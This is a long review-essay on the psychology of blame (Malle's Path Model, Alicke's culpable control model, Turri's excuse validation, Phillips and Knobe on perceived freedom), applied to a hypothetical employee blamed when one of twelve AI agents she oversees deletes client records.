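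The results are less clear-cut for unintended harms, the kind that concern overseers. Participants often asked whether someone could have prevented the event, but they also asked about background details and other people's involvement. "Preventability" also covers both what a person should have done and what she could have done, so these findings don't establish that people consider obligation before capacity. Participants were also unusually well placed to judge carefully, because their task was to work out who was to blame and they could get information just by asking. Someone who reads a headline about deleted records usually can't ask about the employee's workload.

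According to the rival theory, Mark Alicke's culpable control model, a negative first reaction leads people to interpret the evidence so that it supports blame. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, suggests that this model might predict little interest in a person's mental state after a sufficiently bad event, unless observers had to justify their judgement. The studies count against this possible version of the model, and the review cites the information-seeking results as support for the opposing view. But these results don't rule out biased interpretation, because someone can ask the right questions in the right order and still interpret the answers unfairly.

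Malle and colleagues describe further evidence from experiments by Monroe and Malle on how people revise blame. Participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, made a first judgement of blame, and then received new information. They were slower to revise their judgements when the information gave Eric's reasons than when it was about whether he could have prevented the injury. Only his reasons implied that he had acted on purpose, which made participants reconsider the question of intention. Surprise doesn't explain the delay, because it also appeared in a follow-up study where such reversals were more common than the alternative.

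In later work that Malle reviews, people revised their blame in only about 2.5 seconds after learning something relevant, and their first judgement did not noticeably limit the revision. Logs that clear an overseer might therefore still reduce the blame even if they come to light after the first reports. But participants in such experiments have little reason to doubt new facts given by the researcher, while a manager may suspect that the employee is making excuses.

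The sequence may also vary with the situation. Kupfer et al. (2026) argue in *Mental states* that how much weight people give to someone's intentions or beliefs depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, and differs between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment.

### Experiments that vary control

Malle and colleagues cite a review by Weiner (1995) of many studies in which a person's physical capacity to control an unintended outcome strongly predicted blame. For example, people don't blame someone for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition, but they may blame her for not trying a change of diet that would help despite the condition. The condition causes the obesity in both cases, so the difference in blame must come from the options she had. By the same reasoning, an observer could accept that overload caused the employee to miss the deletion and still blame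 her if he thinks she could have paused some of the agents.

*Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) describes an experiment by Williams, Lees-Haley and Price (1996) that varied whether anyone could have avoided a harm. The researchers told participants about a cab driver who refuses to pick up two paraplegic passengers. The couple later try to drive across a bridge, which collapses, and they drown. In one version the cab driver had already crossed safely, so taking the couple would have saved them. In the other he had driven off the bridge himself and survived, but the couple would have died even in his cab. When the deaths were avoidable, participants judged that he had a larger causal role and more control, and they set higher punitive damages against him, although his refusal was the same in both versions.

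This result suggests that capacity can affect judgements earlier than the fifth step. If nothing the employee could have done during the nine seconds would have saved the records, an observer may conclude that her inaction didn't cause the loss, and never need to ask whether she could have prevented it.

Martin and Cushman distinguish whether something else could have happened from whether the person could have done something else. The cab story varies the first, and they designed their own experiments to vary the second. They had 731 people in the United States read four stories each and rate how much punishment the main character deserved. In one story, a doctor has two treatments for a patient with hearing problems. Option A gives a 66% chance of full recovery and option B gives a 33% chance. The doctor has a selfish reason to choose B, because he will be able to publish a prestigious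 paper if the patient does not fully recover. Some participants read that he chose A, while others read that he had to use A because the patient was allergic to the medicine needed for B. The researchers also varied whether he used the better or the worse treatment and whether the patient recovered.

When the better treatment failed, participants assigned more punishment to the doctor who had chosen it than to the doctor who had no alternative. This is odd, because the first doctor had passed up a selfish option, which the second never had the chance to do. Participants rated the moral character of people who chose to do the right thing more highly, and the extra punishment came from seeing them as more of a cause of the outcome, not from suspecting them of bad intentions.

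Martin and Cushman measured punishment because earlier research had found that it depends on both intention and causal role. Their results might therefore not hold for blame. If they do, giving an overseer more discretion could make people harsher towards her without making her better able to prevent harm. Suppose one employee decides which agent's output to read next, and sensibly starts with the riskiest, while another has to follow a queue set by the firm. If both miss the same deletion, people might punish the first more severely because she chose where to look.

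### One failure, four versions

The Path Model's predictions about the same missed failure depend on who was obligated to prevent the harm and who was able to. In each version below, an AI agent deletes the client's records and nobody presses stop.

| Situation | Should the person have stopped it? | Could the person have stopped it? | Predicted blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion takes ten minutes, and the employee ignores an alert on her screen | Yes | Yes | Substantial |
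| The deletion takes nine seconds, while the employee is reading another agent's output | Yes | No | Little or none |
| The accountant sees the ten-minute alert on her screen while she is at lunch, and knows how to press stop | Not as part of his job | Yes | Little or none |
| The accountant is at his own desk and knows nothing about it | No | No | None |

The first two rows differ in capacity, and the prediction fits the difference between Michael's ratings when he could swim and when he was paralysed. The third row is less certain, because many people would say the accountant acquired a duty as soon as he saw the alert. In the fourth row, most observers would never think of him as a cause.

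Researchers have much less evidence about obligation. According to Malle and colleagues, most studies use stories in which the person obviously had a duty, so the results can't show how people assign blame when there is no duty. Malle and colleagues cite Hamilton (1986), who reported that people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and receive more blame when those outcomes occur. But senior people usually also have more power, so some of the extra blame may reflect what observers think a senior person could have done.

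### Having to give grounds for blame

Malle and colleagues claim that blame requires warrant, meaning evidence that the blamer can give if asked. People can say that an act is just wrong without being able to explain why, but it would be much stranger to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". The evidence people offer usually concerns one of the judgements in the model. For example, Malle and colleagues quote a speaker who appealed to capacity, blaming a police department because it could have stopped the trouble early.

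This demand exists because blame can do harm. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, an article on the model, lists harms to the critic and the community as well as to the person blamed, and argues that communities limit these harms by setting standards of evidence. Both that article and *A Theory of Blame* connect this public demand to private judgement. People who expect to have to defend their blame have a reason to check the facts before they reach a conclusion.

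A manager who tells colleagues that the employee should have stopped the deletion may therefore have to explain how she could have done so. Her job description would show that she had a duty to stop it, but he would need other evidence that she was able to, such as a record of an alert that stayed on her screen for ten minutes.

This safeguard depends on somebody being willing and able to challenge the person assigning blame. The firm may be the only party with the logs, and colleagues who don't know how many agents the overseer was watching won't think to ask. Someone who condemns her anonymously online risks little by being wrong. At a disciplinary hearing, the burden of proof may fall on the overseer rather than on the person blaming her.

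### Honest mistakes about capacity

People can misjudge an overseer without disliking her or wanting to punish anyone. The simplest mistake happens because her duty is much easier to see than her workload. An observer who knows that she was in charge of the agents, but not that there were twelve of them, may picture her watching one agent delete files on one screen. He would be right to blame her if that picture were accurate.

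People can also assume too much from an overseer's role. Malle and colleagues say that knowledge of a role can give people an answer before they look for evidence, as when they assume that dentists have an obligation to prevent their patients' pain. Their example concerns obligation, but a title such as "supervisor" could easily lead people to assume capacity as well, since the two often go together in ordinary life. Malle and colleagues cite research by Shultz and others in which people held those with control over others, such as parents, responsible for the wrongdoing of the people they controlled. An overseer with a nominal override has an obligation like a parent's but lacks the control, and people can't tell this from her title.

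Her training may count against her too. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which participants rated people who had knowledge relevant to an outcome as more of a cause of it than people who acted identically without that knowledge. Participants thought of more ways in which a knowledgeable person could have made things turn out differently, and this explained the higher ratings. Gilbert, one of the researchers, says people think that such a person "could have, or should have, acted differently". The same effect might count against an employee who had warned her manager that she couldn't keep up, because the warning would prove that she knew about the risk. It would also be good evidence that she lacked the capacity to deal with it, and the experiments don't show which would matter more to observers.

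Ignorance is not always an excuse either. In *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024) studied people who unknowingly cause a bad outcome. They argue that observers look for a minimally well-meaning intention that would have led to a better outcome, which can include an intention to find out more. Their four studies, which used short written stories, support this. An observer could accept that the employee didn't know about the deletion and still object that she could have checked on that agent.

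The objection is correct for any one of the twelve agents, since the employee could have been reading that agent's output at the time. But she could not have been reading all twelve, and before the deletion she had no reason to choose the one that was about to fail. An observer who knows which agent failed can easily forget that she did not. Drawing attention to a missed precaution can also increase blame. In a study by Creyer and Gürhan (1997) that Malle and colleagues cite, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story made them think about putting on seat belts. An incident report that lists everything that might have prevented the deletion could likewise lead readers to blame the employee more, even if she could have taken none of those steps in time.

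Researchers disagree about how much a bad outcome by itself increases blame. Nobes et al. (2023) discuss two versions of a story that differ only in their endings. Participants judged that one character deserved significantly more blame and punishment when another turned out to be an innocent family friend. Nobes et al. cite a dozen or so related studies and conclude that outcomes strongly affect moral judgement. Malle and colleagues dispute this general claim, saying that early findings were hard to replicate and that the research as a whole was highly inconsistent. Malle concludes from later evidence that the effects of outcomes are weak and depend on a good deal of inference.

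That last point does little to reassure overseers, because if a bad outcome raises blame by changing what observers infer, it could change their view of what the overseer was able to foresee. They would then be following the Path Model's steps correctly but misjudging her capacity. An observer could guard against this by looking at all twelve agents' output from just before the deletion, without knowing which agent failed, and trying to pick out the one that needed attention.

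## How the wish to blame can raise perceived control

An observer who misjudges what the employee could have done may lack the facts, but he may also want somebody to blame. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that this wish is a normal part of judging harm and that it changes how much control people think someone had. On the Path Model, an observer decides whether to blame the employee after working out whether she could have prevented the loss, whereas on Alicke's culpable control model, he often leans towards blaming her first, and his estimate of her control shifts to fit.

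### Three kinds of control

Alicke defines personal control as the freedom to bring about what one wants and avoid what one doesn't. He divides a harmful event into three parts: what the person had in mind, what she did or failed to do, and what happened as a result. Each pair of these parts corresponds to a different kind of control.

| Kind of control | What it depends on | The employee during the nine seconds |
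|---|---|---|
| Volitional behaviour control (mind and behaviour) | Whether she acted freely and knowingly | High, because she chose to read another agent's output |
| Causal control (behaviour and consequence) | How much difference her conduct made | Low, because the deletion was too fast to stop |
| Volitional outcome control (mind and consequence) | Whether she wanted and foresaw the result | Low, unless the observer thinks she should have foreseen it |

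The capacity to prevent a harm falls mostly under volitional outcome control, which includes the ability to foresee the deletion, and causal control, which includes the ability to avert it. All three kinds of control come in degrees, and so do excuses. In Alicke's example, a headache is a weak excuse for bad temper, while a brain tumour may remove blame completely.

So far, Alicke's model is close to the Path Model, and Alicke agrees that people consciously consider such evidence. The models differ on how observers treat that evidence when they already dislike something about the case.

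### From a bad reaction to a judgement of control

In Alicke's account, an observer first has a quick, largely unconscious reaction to the person, her motives, her conduct or the outcome, which he calls a spontaneous evaluation. It can be caused by relevant facts, such as a selfish motive, or by irrelevant ones, such as her looks, race or reputation. A negative evaluation makes the observer want to blame her, and the observer then reviews the evidence in a way that supports blame. Alicke calls this blame validation and describes three ways it works.

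An observer who wants to blame someone may demand less evidence. Alicke cites an experiment by Kassin and Garfield (1991) in which participants read the transcript of a murder trial. Those who also watched a video of the crime scene set a lower standard for conviction than those who watched a video of a different murder or no video.

Someone who wants to blame may also interpret the same evidence differently. In a study by Alicke, Davis and Pezzo (1994), participants read about a psychiatrist who had to decide whether to release a patient, and learned how the decision turned out. They then rated how strongly various facts about the patient supported releasing him. When the decision had ended badly, for example because the released patient assaulted a woman, participants blamed the psychiatrist more and thought the facts supported his decision less.

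Finally, someone who wants to blame a person may look mainly for evidence against them. Mazzocco and Alicke (1999) told participants about a subway passenger who felt threatened by four teenagers asking for money and shot one dead. Participants could read statements from three of four witnesses, two of whom favoured the prosecution and two the defence. Of those told that the teenagers were star athletes raising money for their football team, 75% chose to read more statements from the prosecution's side. Of those told that the teenagers were gang members with a history of robbery and assault, 40% did.

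Blame validation can occur without strong feelings. Alicke argues that people generally prefer to attribute harm to someone's actions rather than to circumstances, partly because they can more easily imagine correcting a driver's recklessness than preventing a rainstorm. So an observer with no feelings about the employee might still attribute the loss to her conduct and give too little weight to the number of agents she had to watch.

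Under this model, people can still accept excuses. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, by Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, describes blame as a hypothesis that forms at once and that later evidence can overturn. For example, a hiker hit in the face by a branch is angry for a moment, then realises that the person who let go of it didn't know anyone was so close behind. Alicke expects the bias to be strongest when the evidence about control is weak or ambiguous. When the evidence clearly shows that someone lacked control, as when a person causes damage during an epileptic seizure, he expects most people to excuse them even if they dislike the result.

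### Cocaine and an anniversary present

The best-known evidence for the model comes from four experiments that Alicke (1992) reported in *Culpable Causation*. In the first, 174 psychology students read about John, who is driving home at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when he hits another car at an intersection and injures its driver. Half the students read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present before his parents saw it, and the other half read that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Alicke also gave the accident a second possible cause, either oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or the other driver running a stop sign.

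The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". In the cocaine group, 69 of the 87 students named John, compared with 43 of the 87 in the present group. Even when the other driver had run the stop sign, 17 of 29 students named John if he meant to hide cocaine, compared with 8 of 29 if he meant to hide the present. His speed was the same in both versions, and what he meant to hide had no effect on the collision.

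The effect looks much smaller when students rated how far John was the cause on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.50 in the cocaine version and 5.70 in the present version. Asking for one primary cause probably magnified this modest difference, because students who thought John and the oil were about equally important had to choose between them. Alicke found no effect of John's motive on how much compensation students awarded the other driver.

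The fourth experiment compared the effect of culpability with the effect of the facts. The 382 participants read a story in which Jack Starn poisons his business partner at dinner, either to gain control of their company or because he carelessly mistakes a jar of poisonous dye for broth. They also learned from the autopsy whether the partner would have died anyway. Alicke scored Starn's causal importance by subtracting the average rating of the other possible causes from Starn's rating. The score was 0.8 points higher when Starn meant to kill his partner than when he made a mistake, and 5.9 points higher when the partner would otherwise have lived than when he would have died anyway. So the wish to blame had some effect on judgements of causation, but a far smaller one than the facts about what would have happened without Starn.

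In the third experiment, 112 students judged chains of events that someone had started with a good or a bad motive. In one chain, a man's letter to a company president about an employee's alcoholism eventually led to the employee's divorce. Students rated the letter-writer's causal role in the divorce at 3.31 out of 10 when his motive was bad and 0.70 when it was good, although he played no part in events after the letter.

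These ratings measured only causation, so they don't show that students thought John was better able to avoid the accident when he was hiding cocaine. The second experiment came closer to measuring perceived ability. In it, 290 students read about Robert, who misses a concert after four delays of equal length. One delay is his own fault, such as police stopping him for speeding, and three are not, such as police stopping him because they mistake his car for a stolen one. Students listed three ways events could have gone differently so that he arrived on time. In each of the four versions of the story, they mentioned the delay that was his fault 50 to 57 times and no other delay more than 36 times.

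However, Robert could have avoided speeding but not a policeman's mistake. Students who considered only what Robert could control would have given similar answers, so this experiment is weak evidence that the wish to blame distorts people's judgments.

Another possible explanation of the results about causation is that people respond to broken norms rather than to bad conduct as such. Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, describe an experiment that separated the two. A group of students gets hold of an exam paper in advance. In some versions the others all cheat and in others none do, and one student, John Granger, either does the same as the group or doesn't. He gets the last A in the class, so another student misses the grade average she needs for medical school. Participants gave Granger by far the lowest causal rating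 when the others cheated and he refused. He broke the group's norm, but in a way that people admire. This result fits the culpable control model better than the norm explanation, though a critic could reply that Granger kept to the more important norm against cheating.

### Whether perceived control itself rises

An observer can exaggerate someone's causal role without exaggerating what that person was able to do. There is less evidence on judgments of ability and avoidability than on judgments of causation.

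In *Culpable Control and Counterfactual Reasoning in the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke, Buckingham and colleagues (2008) asked whether people blame someone more when the harm could easily have turned out otherwise. In their first study, participants did so for a negligent physician but not for one who had taken reasonable precautions. The effect was weaker in the second study, where the victim had contributed to his own death. In the third, a man arrived too late to see his dying mother. It mattered to participants whether he had only just missed her or had never had a chance of seeing her, but only if he had a discreditable reason for being late rather than a good one.

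These results show when people blame someone more because a harm was avoidable. They don't show that dislike makes people see a harm as more avoidable than it was, because the stories themselves stated how close the person came to avoiding it. The Path Model could also explain the physician's case. A physician who took reasonable precautions did what he was obliged to do, so people have no reason to blame him just because a further step would have saved the patient.

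Alicke, Rogers and Taylor report more direct evidence, from a study that measured perceived control. In the scenario, a hijacker forces a pilot at gunpoint to fly to Cuba. Participants thought the pilot had more control and deserved more blame if the diversion happened to reunite him with a girlfriend, although the gun limited his freedom equally either way. If participants took "control" to mean what the pilot was able to do, this is the distortion the model predicts, and it occurred even though the constraint was obvious.

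But participants may have meant something else by "control". In his 2000 article, Alicke says that people have more effective control when they are glad to do what a constraint forces them to do, and he gives the example of a hijacked pilot who secretly wants to crash. In that sense, participants could think the pilot with a girlfriend in Cuba has more control because he is willing, without thinking he was better able to refuse. Alicke and colleagues cite the study as still in preparation and don't report the size of the difference.

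Other evidence concerns foresight, which is half of what the Path Model means by capacity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's to Blame?* describes an experiment by Janice Nadler and colleagues about Frank, a ski resort worker who loses control of a campfire and starts a forest fire. A firefighter dies in a helicopter crash. Some participants read that Frank was a model employee, and others that he was lazy and unreliable. Nadler found that minor flaws like these can make people judge a wrongdoer more harshly even when the flaws have little to do with the offence. *Blaming as a Social Process* (Nadler, 2012) reports that a person's moral character affects how far others think he intended and could have foreseen the harm, and possibly how far they think he caused it. Criminal law expects jurors to judge these questions separately, and treats blameworthiness as the end product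 of those judgements (Nadler and McDonnell, 2011, *Moral Character, Motive, and the Psychology of Blame*).

Blame can also change while perceived freedom stays the same. In research described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people blamed an offender less after reading about the life that had shaped him. They thought he had less control over becoming the kind of person he was, but they didn't think he was any less free to act otherwise.

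It is also unclear whether a distorted view of control causes the extra blame, or whether observers settle on blame first and adjust their view of control only when somebody asks about it. Alicke and colleagues acknowledge that their results are inconsistent on this point. In one of the 1994 studies, a homeowner who has drunk two beers shoots a man he takes for a burglar. Participants gave the beers more causal weight when the man was the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter than when he was a violent criminal. But their causal ratings did not account for the difference in blame, so they seem to have blamed the homeowner first and used the beers to justify it afterwards.

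Accurate logs may change a manager's mind if he blames an overseer because he overestimates what she could have done. If he is only using her supposed control to justify his reaction, he may accept the logs and look for another justification.

### Knowledge without wrongdoing

Perceived control can also rise when observers have nothing against the person. The experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that people see a knowledgeable person as more of a cause, and they used stories chosen to rule out bad intentions. In one story, as Gilbert describes it, Julia's lawnmower malfunctions and destroys her own prize-winning tulips, which she obviously didn't want to lose. Participants were more likely to name Julia as the main cause if her mechanic had told her that the mower was prone to malfunction.

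In the third experiment, participants listed four ways in which the tulips could have survived, then rated how likely each was to happen and to work, and how much Julia could have controlled it. Their suggestions were equally promising whether or not she knew about the fault. But when she knew, they suggested things she could control more, such as having the mower repaired, and their ratings of her control predicted how much they considered her a cause. This increase in perceived control was sensible, because someone who knows about a fault can do more about it.

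Gilbert presents this as a different process from Alicke's, beginning with the facts rather than a moral reaction. It may explain some of Alicke's results. People can easily imagine John without cocaine to hide, and think he should never have had it, but few would wish that he had not bought his parents a present. So in the cocaine version, people can imagine one more way the accident might not have happened.

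The accounts are hard to separate completely. A woman who ignores her mechanic's warning isn't immoral, but she is a little careless, and carelessness was enough to make avoidability matter in the negligent physician's case. Barbara Spellman and Gilbert argue in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the Path Model, that influence may run in both directions and more than once. Blame may prompt thoughts about what the person could have done, which affect how much she seems to have caused the harm, which in turn affects blame.

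Imagining how a harm might have been avoided can also lead to blame without any belief about causation. The 2015 review by Alicke and colleagues describes a study of parents who had lost a child to sudden infant death syndrome. Most did not feel that they had caused the death, but most thought about how the child might have lived if they had acted differently, such as by checking more often. The more often they had such thoughts, the more responsible and guilty they felt. An overseer may judge herself in the same way, going over the moments when she could have looked at the right agent.

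In Gilbert's second experiment, Josh lends his car to Sarah, who has a serious accident. Participants considered Josh more of a cause if he knew the brakes were having problems, but the increase almost disappeared if he had warned her. This is some reason to think that the employee would protect herself by warning her manager that she can't keep up. The parallel isn't exact, because Sarah could have refused the car, whereas the manager might hear the warning and do nothing.

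### When people want to excuse

In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw asked whether a wish to excuse can also distort judgement. In one of their stories, Doreen is driving home in a newly serviced car. Her faulty speedometer shows 55 miles per hour, the speed limit, but she is driving at 60. Participants had to answer correctly that the limit was 55 and that she was driving at 60. Across five stories of this kind, 92% said that the person should not be criticised, and only about half agreed that the person's conduct was incorrect in any sense.

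Asking the plainer question "Did she break the rules?" made little difference; 56% said yes. But people were generally willing to say that someone had broken a rule. When Turri and Blouw left out the details that showed why the person was blameless, only 2 of 95 participants denied that he had broken the rule. When participants could choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91% chose the first.

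The story most relevant to overseers is about Andrew, a ship's technician who has to send a signal during an exercise. His copy of the manual contains a misprint, so he sends the wrong signal. Only 45% of the 71 participants said he broke the rules, and the proportion was about the same whether his mistake started a war or meant someone had to update a database by hand. The most common pair of answers, given by 29 people, was to deny that Andrew broke the rules but agree that he broke them unintentionally.

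Turri and Blouw think that people hear "he broke the rules" as a criticism and say no to avoid criticising someone unfairly. If so, many of these participants understood what Andrew had done. But the explanation can't cover everyone. *Excuse Validation*, a later article by Turri with the same main title, reports a larger study of 329 Americans and Koreans, in which 31% denied that the person had broken the rule even unintentionally. Turri suggests that some people have absorbed the idea that rule-breakers deserve punishment so deeply that they can't admit a blameless person broke a rule. In the same study, 17% said that the person could be blamed, although he had reasonably believed that he was following the rule.

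Turri and Blouw argue that the wish to excuse is in one respect more powerful than the wish to blame, because their participants contradicted facts they had just been told, while Alicke's slanted an ambiguous story. The comparison seems a little unfair, since Turri and Blouw's participants may have had no other answer that let them say nobody was at fault.

These experiments measured whether people think someone broke a rule, not whether they think she was able to follow it. Alicke's model includes the corresponding claim about ability, that observers who react favourably to someone will exaggerate the evidence that excuses her. In a firm, colleagues who say that the employee did not breach her procedures may mean only that she doesn't deserve blame. They may answer differently if asked whether she breached them unintentionally.

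### What the model predicts for an overseer

None of these experiments involved someone supervising AI agents, so the following is a prediction. Suppose every version of the story gives the same facts about what the employee could do: she supervises twelve agents, the deletion takes nine seconds, and there is no sign beforehand of which agent will fail. The model implies that details with no bearing on those facts could still change what observers think she could have done.

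| What observers also learn | Why they might react badly | Predicted mistake about her capacity |
|---|---|---|
| She is very highly paid | They envy her, or expect more of her | They assume that she had the skill and authority to stop the deletion |
| She was shopping online at the time | They think that she was neglecting her work | They overestimate her chance of catching the deletion if she had been working |
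| The client was a small charity for sick children | They feel sorry for the victim | They treat an ordinary entry in the logs as a warning that she should have noticed |

The prediction about pay has the least support. Alicke cites research in which status affected blame, and Alicke, Rogers and Taylor mention envy as a source of blame, but none of the experiments above varied how much someone earned. High pay is also relevant in some ways, since it often goes with greater skill and heavier duties. To find out why people blamed a well-paid overseer more, if they did, a researcher would have to ask them separately about her duty and her ability.

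Visible inattention is a better test. The employee's shopping probably made no difference to the loss, because she would otherwise have been reading some other agent's output and would still have missed the deletion. Alicke accepts that people normally take such facts into account, but says that a negative reaction to someone's conduct can override them. However, in the study of the man who arrived too late to see his dying mother, participants considered whether he had ever had a chance of seeing her, even when he had a discreditable reason for being late. By the same reasoning, proof that nobody could have stopped the deletion should reduce the blame on the employee even if she was shopping.

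Observers could also blame her for shopping at work without believing that she could have saved the records. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could give everyone the same timings, vary only what she was doing, and ask both whether she could have stopped the deletion and how much blame she deserves. If the model is right, both answers will change. If only blame changes, people may be condemning her carelessness while correctly judging what she could have done.

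The order in which people learn the facts could matter too. Alicke and Zell (2009) found that participants blamed a dislikable person more than a likable one, but that the gap shrank when they heard about extenuating circumstances before learning what the person was like. In a 1994 experiment, participants who judged a defendant's legal responsibility before assessing the facts saw those facts as more indicative of guilt than participants who assessed the facts first. A manager who learns about the twelve agents before he hears about the shopping should therefore judge the employee's capacity more accurately than one who hears about the shopping first.

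The model also predicts that people will mostly distort the facts that are open to interpretation. A log showing that the deletion took nine seconds leaves little room for dispute, but people can more easily disagree about whether an odd message from the same agent ten minutes earlier should have worried her. An observer who wants to blame her is therefore most likely to conclude from that message that she could have prevented the loss.

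## Whether people infer ability from blame

Suppose a survey finds that the more people blame the employee with a dozen agents, the more firmly they say that she could have stopped the deletion. Both models predict this. In the Path Model, perceived capacity leads to blame, while in the culpable control model, the wish to blame raises perceived capacity. The two answers could also rise together without either affecting the other, because some people choose high numbers on every scale.

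### What a correlation leaves open

Researchers have used the same kind of correlation to support opposite claims about belief in free will and punishment, but these correlations can't show the direction of causation. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* treats belief in free will as a foundation for punishment, on the view that people who think wrongdoers could have acted otherwise are more willing to punish them. Clark, in *A motivated account of free will belief*, links countries' belief in free will to their crime and homicide rates, and takes this as support for the reverse idea, that wrongdoing makes people want to punish and so believe in free will.

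Experiments can test whether capacity affects blame and whether blame affects perceived capacity. To test the first, a researcher changes the facts about capacity, keeps the rest of the story the same and measures blame, as the studies of paralysis and the collapsing bridge did. To test the second, she has to change something that makes people blame the employee more but is no evidence of what the employee could do, and then measure perceived capacity. The second experiment is much harder to design, because most things that make people angry with someone also reveal a little about that person. Both experiments could find an effect, since each judgment can influence the other.

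A researcher could test whether people blame the employee more because they think she was more able to act. The researcher would vary whether she was shopping online, and would also show half the participants in each group proof that nobody could have stopped the deletion. If shopping increases blame by making her seem more able to act, the proof should remove most of the increase.

### Thrown overboard

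Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, varied whether an act was immoral and measured how free the person seemed. In the first study, 52 people recruited at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, read about a captain whose ship will sink in a storm unless he makes it lighter. In one version he can save it only by throwing his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other only by throwing his wife overboard. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that he "was forced" to do it averaged 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife, although the storm was the same.

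In the second study, a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the hospital's rules require doctors to follow the chief's orders. The 56 participants agreed more that the doctor was forced to prescribe the drug when it would cure a patient he disliked (an average of 4.9) than when it would kill a patient he liked (2.9). The third study asked 60 people whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing, which is closer to a question about ability. The averages were 5.5 for the cure and 2.9 for the killing.

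These differences are large. They correspond to correlations of roughly 0.55, 0.40 and 0.51 between the version people read and the rating they gave, where 0 means no difference.

Phillips and Knobe think that people treat an option as open when they consider it morally right, and as closed when they consider it wrong or not worth thinking about. Nobody takes seriously the option of letting the ship sink to save some cargo, so the captain seems to have had no choice. On this explanation, moral judgement affects how free the captain seems even if nobody wants to blame the captain. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* extends the idea that morality affects which alternatives seem relevant, using it to explain judgements of causation, intention, and whether someone did a thing or merely allowed it.

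The wording could also explain these answers. People say "he was forced to" when they are excusing someone, so a participant who understood the captain's choices perfectly well might still reject the sentence about the wife because it sounds like an excuse. Turri and Blouw's participants seem to have avoided "he broke the rules" for a similar reason. The word "really" raises the same doubt about the third study, since a doctor who could refuse only by breaking hospital rules has the option in one sense but not in another.

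Phillips and Knobe also tried to establish the order in which participants made their judgements. Participants in the third study had rated how moral the doctor was, and these ratings correlated closely with the ratings of his options (0.67). Phillips and Knobe used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between the version of the story and the moral ratings remained after allowing for the ratings of his options. The link fell from 0.46 to 0.16. They concluded that perceived options affect this moral judgement rather than the reverse. They therefore proposed an earlier moral judgement, which they had not measured, to explain why perceived options differed.

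But a mediation analysis estimates how strong the links would be if an assumed order were correct. If we run the calculation in the reverse order on the same published figures, allowing for the moral ratings reduces the link between the story and the ratings of the doctor's options from about 0.51 to about 0.26, which is also a statistically significant drop. So the answers of these 60 people fit either order. Random assignment shows that the story influenced the ratings, but participants gave both ratings in the same sitting, and nothing in the study changed one independently of the other.

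### Who the story is about

Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, changed the story so that a sailor threw the cargo or the passengers overboard for the captain. They asked some of 120 people recruited online whether the sailor was forced to do this, and the others whether the captain forced him to. The two questions should get the same answer, because if the captain forced the sailor, then the sailor was forced. People answered them alike for the cargo, but for the passengers they agreed more that the captain forced the sailor than that the sailor was forced. The combined effect of the wording and the act accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. In a version about soldiers ordered to torture captured rebels, average agreement was 5.54 that the commander forced the soldiers and 4.53 that the soldiers were forced.

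Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves, and the result is less paradoxical than it looks. In the last experiment, which is more useful here, all 53 participants in the analysis answered the same question, whether the captain forced the sailor. The story followed either the captain or the sailor through the storm, but the order, the storm and the drownings were the same in both versions. The average answer was 5.11 when the story followed the captain and 3.96 when it followed the sailor, a correlation of about 0.30. An incident report that follows the employee through her morning might therefore make the firm's demands on her seem less of a constraint than one that follows the manager who set them.

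Another of their experiments gives some reason to expect a weaker effect for overseers. When the chief of surgery knew what the drug would do, people rated him as having forced the doctor more if it killed the patient than if it cured her. When he didn't know, the average ratings were 3.26 for the death and 4.17 for the cure, but with 37 people that difference wasn't reliable. The employee didn't know about the deletion either. If moral judgement mainly changes perceived freedom when someone knowingly does wrong, the results for the captain and the doctor are a poor basis for predicting how people will see the employee.

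### The dispute over free will

Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, made the bolder claim that the desire to hold wrongdoers responsible strengthens people's belief that humans in general have free will. Their five studies included experiments in which people reported more belief in free will after considering an immoral act than after considering a neutral one. Clark describes a larger set of ten studies. In one, participants thought that morally bad historical figures had had more freedom of choice than good ones. In another, students who believed that somebody in their class had cheated expressed more belief in free will, which Clark attributes to a stronger wish to punish.

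Monroe and Ysidron (2019) tried to replicate the experiments three times, twice following the original procedure exactly and once closely. Reading about immoral behaviour did not increase belief in free will in any of the three attempts, but people did attribute more free will to a person who behaved immorally than to one who behaved neutrally. FORRT's *Free to punish*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

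In Monroe and Ysidron's explanation of the part that replicated, people expect others to follow norms, so when someone departs from one, they infer that she must have strongly wanted to, and they count acting on a strong desire as acting freely. This explanation does not involve a wish to blame. It should apply to good or merely strange behaviour as well as bad, and their fourth experiment supported that prediction. *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?* instead proposes that outrage pushes people to see harmful acts as free, whereas their reactions to good acts depend more on the circumstances.

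Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019) replied in *Motivated free will belief* with 14 new studies of 4,014 people and three meta-analyses. They analysed judgements about a particular wrongdoer's free will separately from general belief in free will.

| What people judged | Studies included | Number of studies (participants) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrongdoer's free will | All | 22 (7,619) | 0.25 |
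| The wrongdoer's free will | Comparison with neutral behaviour | | 0.30 |
| The wrongdoer's free will | Comparison with other bad behaviour | | 0.05 |
| Free will in general | All | 27 (8,100) | 0.13 |
| Free will in general | Without measures that might reflect moral responsibility | 26 (7,953) | 0.12 |
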